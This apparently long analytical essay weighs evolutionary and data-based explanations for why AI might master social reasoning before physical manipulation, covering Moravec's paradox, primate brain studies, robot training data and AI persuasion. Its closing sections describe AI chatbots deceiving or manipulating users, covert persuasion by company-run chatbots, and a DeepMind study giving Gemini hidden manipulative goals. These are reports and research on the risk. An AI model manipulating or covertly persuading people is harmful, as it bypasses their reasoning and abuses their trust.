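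The jump should still count, even though it is recent. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest software horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 for a model released ten weeks earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. She would have done better to give the latest data more weight.

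For robots, a few more months should be enough to tell the two trends apart. If the odds against π0 keep doubling every five weeks, they will pass 600 to 1 by late February 2027, compared with around 150 to 1 at the older pace. We can't make a comparable forecast for social modeling until someone gives successive models the same hard test.

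## Does evolution tell us which is harder?

Evolutionary history gives some reason to expect machines to match people at mathematics before movement, but it is a poor guide to how hard social ability will be for them. People's skill at judging one another is partly ancient and partly recent, and biologists still disagree about how much social life contributed to the growth of the human brain. The evolutionary argument also concerns skills that engineers design from scratch, whereas today's AI systems learn mostly from records of what people have said and done.

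### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. He had already reported in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that an average computer of the early 1980s could add a million large numbers in a second, but the computer that controlled his robot took five hours to drive it across a room.

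His explanation can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection has had longer to refine older skills, so people perform them more efficiently.
2. The more refined a skill is in people, the harder it is to build a machine that matches them.
3. Perception and movement are much older than abstract reasoning.
4. It should therefore be harder to match people at perception and movement than at abstract reasoning.

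The second premise depends on how efficiently the brain does different jobs. Moravec calculated that one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding machine, could add a thousand numbers a second. A whole brain rewired this way could add 100 billion a second, 100,000 times as many as the computers of the time. People are slow at arithmetic, and so easy for computers to beat, because their brains are organized for other things. But a large part of the brain is organized for seeing, and it sees about as efficiently as the rewired brain would add. Moravec estimated that computers were about 100,000 times too slow to match it.

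### Where social judgment falls

Lists of ancient skills usually include judging people's motives, along with recognizing faces and catching a ball. That would put social ability on the hard side of the paradox, although conversation can look like a kind of reasoning, which is on the easy side. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction on the highest peaks, next to locomotion and hand-eye coordination.

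Two years later, Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, gave rough ages that put social skills in between.

| Skill | Rough age | Predicted difficulty for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and movement | Hundreds of millions of years | Hardest |
| Social instincts | Several million years | In between |
| Calculation and other written procedures | Up to 10,000 years | Easiest |

Given these ages, AI should match people at mathematics first, social judgment second and movement last. The size of the gaps depends on how difficulty grows with age, which the argument doesn't specify. Suppose movement is 500 million years old, social judgment 5 million and mathematics 10,000. If difficulty is proportional to age, social judgment is only 1% as hard as movement, which puts it close to mathematics. If each tenfold increase in age adds the same amount of difficulty, social judgment is slightly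 closer to movement than to mathematics.

Some social skills also evolved earlier than others. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that chimpanzees look toward the place where someone wrongly believes an object is hidden, so some ability to track false beliefs may be older than our species. Arguing about the voting age requires language, which is much newer. By the evolutionary argument, machines should be better at debating people than at reading their faces.

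All of this fits AI's record fairly well. By late 2026, AI systems could do research calculations in physics and out-argue champion debaters in text, but they often misread people in pictures and could not reliably insert a plug. A simpler explanation, that language models learned mostly from text, would also account for much of this pattern.

Moravec himself expected a different order, with robots moving around competently well before they understood anyone. In 1984 he predicted fair motor and perceptual competence in less than a decade. In 2000 he forecast a first generation of household robots with the minds of lizards and a second that could learn like simple mammals. The third would think like small primates and have psychological models of the world around them, and only the fourth would reason like people.

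Evolutionary history therefore supports two opposite forecasts. Machines will master movement last if that history shows how hard each skill is to match, but first if engineers follow the path evolution took. Moravec favored following that path because evolution had shown that it worked, and he doubted that reasoning programs would ever acquire broad common sense in words. Language models have since acquired a good deal of it without a body or hand-written rules.

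### Did large brains evolve for social life?

A few million years of intense selection might refine a skill more than a much longer period of weak selection, so a skill's age isn't the only clue to how much evolution refined it. According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with one another. A monkey in a large group has to keep track of its allies and rivals, and of who is allied with whom. Nicholas Humphrey proposed a version of this idea in 1976, and Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed it in the 1980s as "Machiavellian intelligence". Selection for social intelligence could reinforce itself, because cleverer rivals would make cleverness more valuable to the next generation.

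The best-known evidence came from Robin Dunbar in 1992. He compared primate species by the size of the neocortex, a brain region involved in learning and processing information, relative to the rest of the brain. Species that lived in larger groups had relatively larger neocortexes, while the share of fruit in their diet made no apparent difference.

If the social brain hypothesis is right, social judgment may be harder to match than its evolutionary age suggests. Much of the brain's recent growth would have evolved to support it, so AI would be competing with people at something close to their specialty. This is a reason to expect AI to be slow to master social skills, although people sometimes cite the importance of social intelligence to suggest the opposite.

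Later work weakened the evidence for the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains to manage social life. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used a much larger sample of primates than earlier studies and accounted for body size and how closely the species were related. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, but neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size.

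DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* mentions two explanations for the link between eating fruit and having a larger brain. Fruit ripens in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought than eating leaves. It is also a richer food, which could help supply the energy a large brain needs. If the second explanation is the main one, diet shows how some primates could support large brains but not what they used them for.

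The 2017 study did not settle the question either. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) reached the conclusion in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that the answer depended on how brain size was measured. Social behavior was consistently associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, and diet with brain size relative to body size. Animals can rank differently on these measures. A gorilla has a much larger brain than a gibbon, but a smaller one for its body size.

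Studies of living primates can show which traits accompany large brains, but not what caused them. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, investigated the causes with a mathematical model of growth. A brain uses energy that could otherwise build the body or support offspring, so the model calculates what brain size would justify the energy it uses under different kinds of challenge. The best match to human brain and body sizes came from a mixture of 60% ecological challenges, such as finding food alone, 30% challenges that people met by cooperating, and 10% competition between groups. The model gives most weight to the physical environment, but the cooperative share is also partly social, since hunting with others requires some understanding of what they will do.

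Even if biologists settled this debate, we would learn little about machines, because the reason a brain grew may differ from what it is good at now. DeCasien suggests that selection for technological innovation might have enlarged the human brain first, and that people then used the enlarged parts for social life. Brain size is also only a rough guide to ability. Ravens have far smaller brains than great apes, yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that they did about as well on both kinds of test.

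### Children and apes on the same tests

Giving people and apes the same tests is a more direct way to find out what is special about human minds. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours, spread over several days, on 16 tasks.

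In one physical task, participants had to track a hidden reward as its location changed. In another, they had to use a stick to get a reward that was out of reach. The social tasks included solving a problem after watching someone else solve it, and working out what a person had tried and failed to do.

| Share correct (%), from Herrmann and colleagues | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
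| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward that changes location | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Using a noise to find a reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Understanding a failed attempt | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks but scored about twice as high on social ones. If humans were just generally more intelligent than apes, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which children then use to learn everything else their culture teaches, including mathematics.

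The scores can be used to compare species, but not to compare the two kinds of task. A participant could succeed by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but on only a third of the social ones, so the children's scores of 74% on the social tasks and 68% on the physical ones don't show that they were better with people than with objects.

One objection is that all the testers were human, so the apes had to read the behavior of another species. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no significant difference when an ape took the person's place. The choice of tasks is harder to defend. The tasks tested social skills that matter for joining a human culture, and chimpanzees might have done better on tests based on their own social life, such as predicting which rival will back down.

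The children's advantage may also be broader than social skill. They beat the apes at using a noise to work out where a reward was hidden. Beliefs and intentions are hidden causes too, so Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that people may have a general ability to infer causes they can't see.

Later studies gave the tests to other primates. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on most of them. *The lemur baseline* compared seven nonhuman species, from mouse lemurs to chimpanzees, and found differences in their physical scores but not in their social ones. This suggests that the social skills these tests measure changed little until some time after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago. But the social tests may simply be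 bad at measuring animals' social skills, since even the scores of mouse lemurs and chimpanzees didn't differ.

The children's social skills were far ahead of the apes' but their physical skills were not, so an AI system's abilities could plausibly be uneven in the same way. If the most distinctively human social skills are also recent, Moravec's first premise implies that they are closer in difficulty to mathematics than to movement.

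The experiment does not show that social skills are easier to build. Two-year-olds and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks because both inherited very old abilities, which may still be hard to engineer. The experiment also gives no reason to think that an AI system with good social skills would acquire physical ones as a child does. Children handle objects all day while learning from people whose bodies are much like their own.

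### Does the paradox reflect which tasks people notice?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a pattern for evolution to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, because they are boring. They also tend to ignore tasks that are very hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, because they make no progress on them.

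Suppose there are 400 tasks. A hundred are easy for both people and machines, a hundred are hard for both, a hundred are easy only for people and a hundred are easy only for machines. Knowing that a task is easy for people then doesn't help us predict whether it is easy for machines, and the correlation is zero. If researchers discuss only the last two groups, every task that is easy for people will appear hard for machines, and the correlation will be −1. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, an earlier online post, made much the same point and concluded that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are mostly unrelated rather than opposite.

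The best reply, made by readers of AI as Normal Technology, is that Moravec's paradox compares the physical world with abstract problems and was never a claim about all tasks. One reader noted that 32 bytes are enough to record the position of the pieces on a chessboard, while no practical amount of data could fully describe a flower. On this view, robotics is hard because the physical world contains so much detail, and it seems easy because evolution equipped us to deal with that detail.

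Narayanan's objection defeats the popular slogan that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI, but it is much weaker against a comparison between a few abilities chosen in advance, such as movement, social judgment and mathematics. With only three abilities, though, a correct prediction of their order is weak evidence, because a random guess would be right one time in six.

Narayanan's second objection concerns computer vision, which was a standard example of the paradox until machines became much better at recognizing objects around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that advance had existed since the 1980s, so Moravec's readers could easily have concluded that vision would stay hard for much longer than it did. Narayanan warned that the paradox offered the same false comfort about robots, and general models became much better at controlling robots later that year.

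But the history of vision also supports part of Moravec's account. He thought machines saw badly because computers were too slow, and Narayanan says the breakthrough had to wait until researchers started using graphics chips, which do this kind of work much faster. Moravec may have been right about why vision was hard, even though the paradox was a poor way to predict how long it would stay hard.

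Narayanan's doubts about machine reasoning have held up less well. He argued that we could learn little about open-ended work such as scientific research from AI's success in closed domains such as chess. GPT-6 Astra's success at research calculations in physics later that year counts against this. He could fairly reply that these problems had definite answers, and that he had suggested the real limit on AI in fields such as law was a lack of reliable feedback. That explanation has nothing to do with evolution, and it would also apply to much of social life, where people rarely find out whether they read someone correctly.

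A reader of the earlier post suggested that opinions about difficulty may change so suddenly because the range between what people find easy and what they find very hard is narrow compared with the full range of possible ability. Most people can keep track of 3 symbols in their heads and almost none can manage 30, while computers handle billions. A machine improving steadily would spend a long time far below human level, pass through the human range quickly, and end up far above it. If physical skills work this way, a robot that seems hopeless may be only a few years from being better than people.

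### How well each premise holds up

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, broadly accepts the first premise, that older skills are more refined, but argues that a skill must also have been valuable throughout its history. Basic communication is old, yet natural selection did little to improve it before humans, because being a good communicator is of little use when everyone else is bad at it. Judging a rival's intentions, however, is useful even to an animal that is the only one able to do it. Selection may therefore have acted on social judgment for much longer than on language.

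Erdil proposes estimating how much evolution has refined a skill by how little it varies between people with similar training, since selection tends to remove differences. Nearly everyone walks well, while some mathematicians are perhaps ten times as productive as others. By this test, everyday social skills that almost all adults share should be harder to automate than running a large company, a skill that varies enormously between people.

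The test's result for persuasion is unclear. Elite debaters were less than twice as persuasive as random laypeople, a fairly small difference given how much more practice they had. By the test, persuasion should therefore have been hard to automate, but AI beat both groups. The units aren't comparable, though, and some physical skills vary a lot too. One of Erdil's readers noted that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained.

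The third premise, that perception and movement are older than reasoning, is the safest, though Narayanan argues that reasoning may not be a separate skill, because it builds on much older abilities. Someone working out whether a sofa will fit through a door, for example, is reasoning but also imagining the sofa as it turns. Most social skills also combine reasoning with older abilities, which makes it harder to say how old they are.

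The second premise, that refined skills are hard to engineer, is the weakest when applied to current AI, because evolution mainly refined a way of learning rather than the skills themselves. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the connections in a brain about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. The genome can specify some instincts and the general design of the brain, but people have to learn most of what they know. A machine that learns less efficiently might still acquire the same skills if it has much more data.

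The time evolution took to produce an ability also doesn't tell us how long it takes to copy it. A cook may spend 20 years perfecting a recipe that someone else can follow in an afternoon, if the cook wrote it down. People have written a great deal about one another's motives, quarrels and feelings, but very little about how hard to squeeze a wet glass, partly because everyone already knows and partly because it's hard to put into words.

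Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) accepts the evolutionary story but treats the paradox as a shortage of data. The company trained its robot model on household tasks such as washing a greasy pan, usually with less than nine hours of recordings per task, and the model succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. An ordinary vision-language model given the same task training, but no earlier training on robots, never succeeded. The tasks and their evolutionary history were the same for both models, so the difference must have come from what each had already learned.

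## Do training data and feedback explain the order better?

AI may get good first at whatever people have recorded in bulk and computers can score easily. This would explain AI's early lead in social ability, and it explains better than evolution does why some robots can walk but can't insert a plug. It explains less well why general models suddenly became much better at controlling robots in the autumn of 2026.

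Training data and feedback are separate causes. Data gives a system examples to imitate, such as a transcript of a negotiation or a recording of someone folding a towel. Feedback is a score for the system's own attempts. Someone learning to ride a bicycle learns a little from watching other people but much more from trying it and falling off.

### What text records

When two people argue by email, the emails contain the whole argument, so a model that learns to predict them is learning to write the kind of text it will later use to argue with someone. The web has a vast number of examples of people persuading, haggling and apologizing in writing, along with novels that state what the characters are thinking.

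Predicting text also often depends on keeping track of what people think and want. Suppose a story says that Tom praised the soup, then poured it into a plant pot after his host left the room. That ending is likely only if Tom was being polite. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has argued that next-word prediction teaches a model about people's "hopes, dreams, and motivations", according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

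Robots learn from demonstrations that pair camera images with movements. The sentence "She lifted the glass" contains neither, and it also leaves out how heavy the glass was and how hard she gripped it. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text and notes that no comparable public stock of robot data exists.

Text records textbook physics very well. This is consistent with GPT-6 Astra succeeding at research calculations but struggling to judge whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars.

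### A four-year-old and a language model

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the startup AMI Labs, is the best-known advocate of the view that text leaves out too much. In his favorite argument, he compares the data used to train a language model with what a young child sees.

In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) put the text used to train a large model at 10 trillion tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. It would take a person 170,000 years to read. For the child, he used two more figures, which appear in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second:

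16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

On these figures, the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model. By 2026 LeCun was making a weaker claim. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as a four-year-old has seen.

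The earlier figure for the child was probably too high. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate that the optic nerve carries closer to 2 million bytes a second, which cuts the child's total to about a tenth. The amount of useful information is lower still, because one moment's view of a kitchen is nearly identical to the next.

Counting bytes doesn't explain why AI would learn about people before objects, because much of what a child sees is other people. And children born blind grow up understanding that cups fall and water spills, although they miss nearly all of the data in LeCun's calculation.

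A better test is to give an AI system more video than any child has seen. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of V-JEPA 2 trained on 1.73 million hours of video, over 100 times a four-year-old's waking life. The model correctly classified 52% of the videos in IntPhys 2 as possible or impossible. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 96%. A similar model trained on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children scored 50%, so the child's point of view didn't help either. The paper suggests that children may need to connect what they see with their own movements, which ordinary video doesn't record.

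The way a system learns also matters. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a model on 868 hours of video from young children's cameras. The model saw one whole frame and at most 10% of another taken less than half a second later, and had to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the visible patches of the later one mainly show how things moved. The model scored near 100% on most parts of a test about a hand pushing or lifting objects, and a version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. V-JEPA 2 did not do as well when trained on the same children's video.

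The test was fairly easy, though. V-JEPA 2 with its usual training also scored close to 100% on most of it, despite doing little better than guessing on IntPhys 2. The test leaves out objects that disappear from view and doesn't check whether a model understands weight.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the amount of data. A model can give a probability to every possible next word because there are only so many words, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next video frame. For example, when a camera turns toward an unseen part of a room, a model can't know what picture is on the wall. Video of the physical world is plentiful, so if LeCun is right, the problem is less a shortage of recordings than the difficulty of learning from them.

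### The robot data gap

The shortage is much clearer for recordings that show a robot how to move. UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated its size in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of recordings of people steering robots by remote control totaled about one year and took under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take about 100,000 years.

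Remote control is hard to scale up because each recording ties up a robot and a person. Potter adds that the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Companies have therefore started recording people instead of robots. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a clothing factory that pays workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to sew with cameras on their heads. The retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours of such video in two years. The robotics company Generalist has half a million hours of data from devices worn by people, and NVIDIA has a million hours, of which it released 100,000 in November 2026, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026).

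| Recordings | Approximate length in years |
|---|---|
| Largest remote-control robot dataset, August 2025 | 1 |
| Generalist's recordings of people, April 2026 | 57 |
| NVIDIA's recordings of people, November 2026 | 114 |
| JD's target for 2028 | 1,140 |
| YouTube, Goldberg's estimate | 35,000 |
| Text and images for a vision-language model | 100,000 |

An hour of a person's movements is probably less useful than an hour of a robot's. If they were equally useful, NVIDIA's collection would shrink the gap from 100,000 to 1 to about 900 to 1. NVIDIA tracks the head and hands, which makes it easier to translate a person's movements into a robot's, but O'Shei notes that the recordings don't capture touch or the forces at each joint. An unnamed expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) says that preparing an hour of footage can cost 500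 to 700 yuan, compared with about 100 yuan to film it.

Even so, recordings of people help. Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on them without robot data, then added about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Success rate (%), from Generalist | No earlier training | GEN-0 (2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
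| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |

Comparing the first two columns gives better evidence of the recordings' value because both used the GEN-0 design, whereas GEN-1 also had better algorithms, more computing power and feedback from its own attempts. The company chose the tasks and reported the results itself, and it says that other tasks fell short of 99%. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 learned from over 400,000 hours of first-person video and made a smaller gain, from 50% to 70% progress on 72 tasks, according to 易.

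Goldberg's comparison may also exaggerate how much data robots need. A chatbot's training text, which would take a person 100,000 years to read, covers subjects such as tax law, chemistry and Portuguese that a robot doesn't need for packing phones.

Goldberg expects data to produce general-purpose robots eventually. But he disagrees with people like Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who, according to The Robot Report, expect the approach behind chatbots to give humanoid robots skills such as surgery within a few years. He proposes putting robots to work at narrow jobs, using conventional engineering where learning falls short, and saving the data they record. Package-sorting robots from Ambi Robotics, a company he cofounded, collected 22 years of data in four years. That is far more than the remote-control dataset contains, but it covers only package handling.

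### Scoring attempts automatically

With reinforcement learning, a system can learn without examples if something can score its attempts. Suppose a simulated robot has to put a block in a bowl. At first its movements are nearly random, and almost every attempt fails. The simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so one line of code can check whether the block ended up in the bowl. Training then makes the movements from successful attempts more likely and the others less likely, and the robot tries again. Because the score comes only at the end, the training method has to work out which movements contributed to it.

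The advantage of simulation is speed. If a real robot needed 30 seconds for each attempt, including putting the block back, a million attempts would take nearly a year. A thousand simulated robots moving at the same speed would finish in about eight hours. Code and mathematical proofs can also be tested quickly, since a computer can run the code or check the proof.

The score is reliable only if the simulator is accurate. Goldberg reports that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. Gripping something depends on tiny changes in friction and surface shape, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot may learn a grip that works only with the simulator's version of friction.

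AI-generated worlds might eventually help. Quartz describes Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that creates realistic virtual worlds where AI agents can learn by trial and error. But these worlds can look right and still simulate physical properties like friction incorrectly.

### Scores from people

Developers can't automatically check whether a conversation has changed someone's beliefs. A million 14-minute persuasive conversations would take about 233,000 hours of people's time. If the goal were lasting change, developers would also have to wait months to find out whether each round of training had worked. By this reasoning, a model's social skills should improve slowly once it has learned what it can from text.

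However, developers already collect people's reactions on a large scale. According to The Yale Review, AI companies employ thousands of workers for tasks such as choosing the best of several replies, and use the choices for further training. LeCun describes how a second neural network can rate a model's candidate answers and pick the best. Once such a network has learned to predict what people prefer, it can score many new replies in seconds. Post-training for persuasion has used a similar method. Social media companies have long trained their feeds on clicks and viewing time, which cost almost nothing to collect.

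These scores measure immediate reactions, mostly from strangers. A model trained on them should learn what pleases or persuades people in general, but not much about what will matter to a particular person next year. The persuasion experiments roughly fit this pattern, since AI beat champion debaters but information about the listener added little.

Some social tasks can be scored easily and automatically. In a simulated negotiation, for example, a program can score a deal by its price. A small model trained on such scores reached deals with a stubborn simulated seller about six times as often as GPT-5.4 did, so the slow improvement expected under this argument doesn't apply to every social skill.

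### Checking the predictions

Differences in data and feedback predict the same order as Moravec's evolutionary argument. Mathematics comes first because it has plenty of text and answers that a computer can check. Social ability comes second because it also has plenty of text but is harder to score. Handling objects comes last because it has little suitable data and its simulators are unreliable. We therefore can't tell from the order alone which explanation is right.

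Walking is a better test because the two explanations predict different results. If older skills are harder to build, walking should be harder than using hands, since animals have walked for hundreds of millions of years and primates' skill with their hands is much more recent. In robots, walking is easier, as the simulation argument predicts, though this may be partly because walking tolerates larger errors.

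The prediction that text would give models an early lead in social reasoning has held up well. In January 2024, GPT-4 came close to adults on stories about nested beliefs, while AI still struggled badly with robotics and spatial tests. The lead also disappears when models have to watch people in pictures instead of reading about them, which makes sense if it came from text. But plentiful text hasn't made models reliable at tracking who knows what. Stories may rarely state who knows what because readers can work it out.

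The predictions about physical skills fit the record until the summer of 2026, when there had been no measurable progress on precision tasks for a year. Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, although soft objects are hard to simulate. GPT-6 Astra's 11 failures with the plug still fit the predictions.

LeCun's account fits the evidence less well here. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience there in April 2026 that systems built on language were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", but five months later GPT-6 Astra was putting blocks in bowls. He is more convincing when he says that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, since general models still load almost no dishes.

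A shortage of robot data can't easily explain why a general model beat π0.5, a policy trained on robot recordings, on the RoboDojo test. The result may partly reflect how general models usually control robots, which is by writing code. Code is plentiful on the web and easy to score, so this turns part of a physical problem into the kind of problem the models have trained on most. But the newest models control robots much better than their coding skill predicts, and their developers haven't said whether the extra ability comes from robot recordings, training in simulators or something else.

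Feedback also leaves part of the order unexplained. A computer can generate any number of stories about who saw whom move a key and automatically check answers to questions about them, yet models still get many of these questions wrong. Perhaps nobody has trained them seriously on such stories. Automatic scoring improves a model only if a company decides to train with it, so the order in which abilities improve may depend partly on what companies expect to sell.

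The large collections of human recordings should help settle how much the missing sense of touch matters. If robots trained mainly on them learn to insert plugs, the main problem was the amount of data. If the robots still fail after training on millions of hours of recordings, they probably need data that includes force, or practice with real plugs.

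## What would a lead in social ability mean for manipulation?

AI that is better with people than with objects can already do some kinds of harm, because deceiving or pressuring someone requires only text or voice. How much harm it does depends largely on whether it can get people's attention. Getting attention is a serious obstacle to swaying an election, which requires changing many minds, but a smaller one to fraud, because a criminal can profit from a handful of victims.

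### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Suppose a widow asks a chatbot whether to move her savings into a new fund. The chatbot could persuade her by pointing out the fund's lower fees. It could deceive her by falsely claiming that the fund has never lost money. It could also manipulate her without lying, by dwelling on her fear of becoming a burden to her children and urging her to decide tonight.

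*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats deception as a kind of manipulation, and manipulation as a kind of persuasion. It counts influence as manipulative when it bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and calls this a process harm. If a widow is manipulated into putting her savings in a fund, she suffers a process harm even if the fund does well. If she loses her savings, that is an outcome harm. Honest advice can also change her mind and lead her to lose money, so neither result proves that anyone manipulated her.

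A chatbot doesn't need a body to manipulate people, and it can talk to thousands of them at once, whereas a robot can be in only one home at a time. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, spent about five cents on computing for each persuasive conversation. By comparison, the hardest robot tasks cost about $115 in computing per success in November 2026.

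### How many people could AI persuade?

A simple model of influence multiplies four terms:

people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Chen and colleagues measured most of the model's inputs. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, the increase had shrunk to about 5 points, roughly 38% of the original effect. To see how many people would talk to a chatbot outside a survey, they ran ads on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ads, 73 (0.88%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

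Now suppose a campaign showed this ad to 130 million people, about half of all American adults:

130 million × 0.88% × 13% × 38% ≈ 57,000 people

This assumes that the ad would work as well on a national scale and that people who clicked on it would be as easy to persuade as paid survey participants. They probably wouldn't be, since Chen and colleagues found them less willing to engage with the chatbot. The effect would also keep fading. If only 15% of it eventually remained, for example, the total would drop to about 22,000 people.

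Doubling any term doubles the result, so the most important term is the one with the most room to grow.

| Term | Value used | Upper limit | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 130 million | About 260 million American adults | 2 times |
| Share who engage | 0.88% | 100% | 113 times |
| Effect per conversation | 13 points | 100 points | 8 times |
| Share that lasts | 38% | 100% | 2.6 times |

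Engagement has by far the most room to increase. Better social skills would mainly increase the effect per conversation, which can't get near 100 points in practice because many people already agree or won't change their minds. The 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues measured in 2026, on a different policy, would raise the total from 57,000 to about 93,000. Getting 10% of people to engage would raise it to about 650,000.

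### The skeptics' case

Skeptics conclude that reach and attention limit AI's influence more than skill does. Conventional campaigns have an advantage on both, because people see an unskippable video ad without having to start a conversation. YouTube estimated that a month of such ads could reach 42 million people.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads, but this comparison depends on how much of the effect measured in a survey would remain in real life. They assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect and that video ads would keep 1%, the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked about ads. With the experts' median answer of 14%, video ads would cost about $7 per voter. However, the models in that study were about as persuasive as campaign ads, while the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested for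 their 2026 paper were more persuasive.

A company with a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy people's attention, but its users choose what to talk about. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in one week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. People easily notice when a chatbot forces a subject on them, as they did in May 2025 when Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

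I find the skeptics' case convincing for outside groups that have to recruit listeners, but weaker for companies that control very popular chatbots.

If a chatbot had 100 million users and half of them didn't already agree with the company, the 1-point effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion would change 500,000 minds. That is more than three times the roughly 150,000 people the ad campaign would have persuaded before its effect faded. But the chatbot's true effect could be zero, and nobody has measured whether it lasts.

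Covert persuasion also works better on subjects that people are already discussing. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to talk about social media with a chatbot that quietly presented social media more positively to some of them. The covert slant had nearly half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and 60% of the shift remained three weeks later. A company might therefore have more influence over users' views on subjects they often raise, such as what to buy, than over their politics.

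### Testing for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how often a model manipulates people and whether the manipulation works. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations and not to deceive people in others. A comparison group read cards that favored one option.

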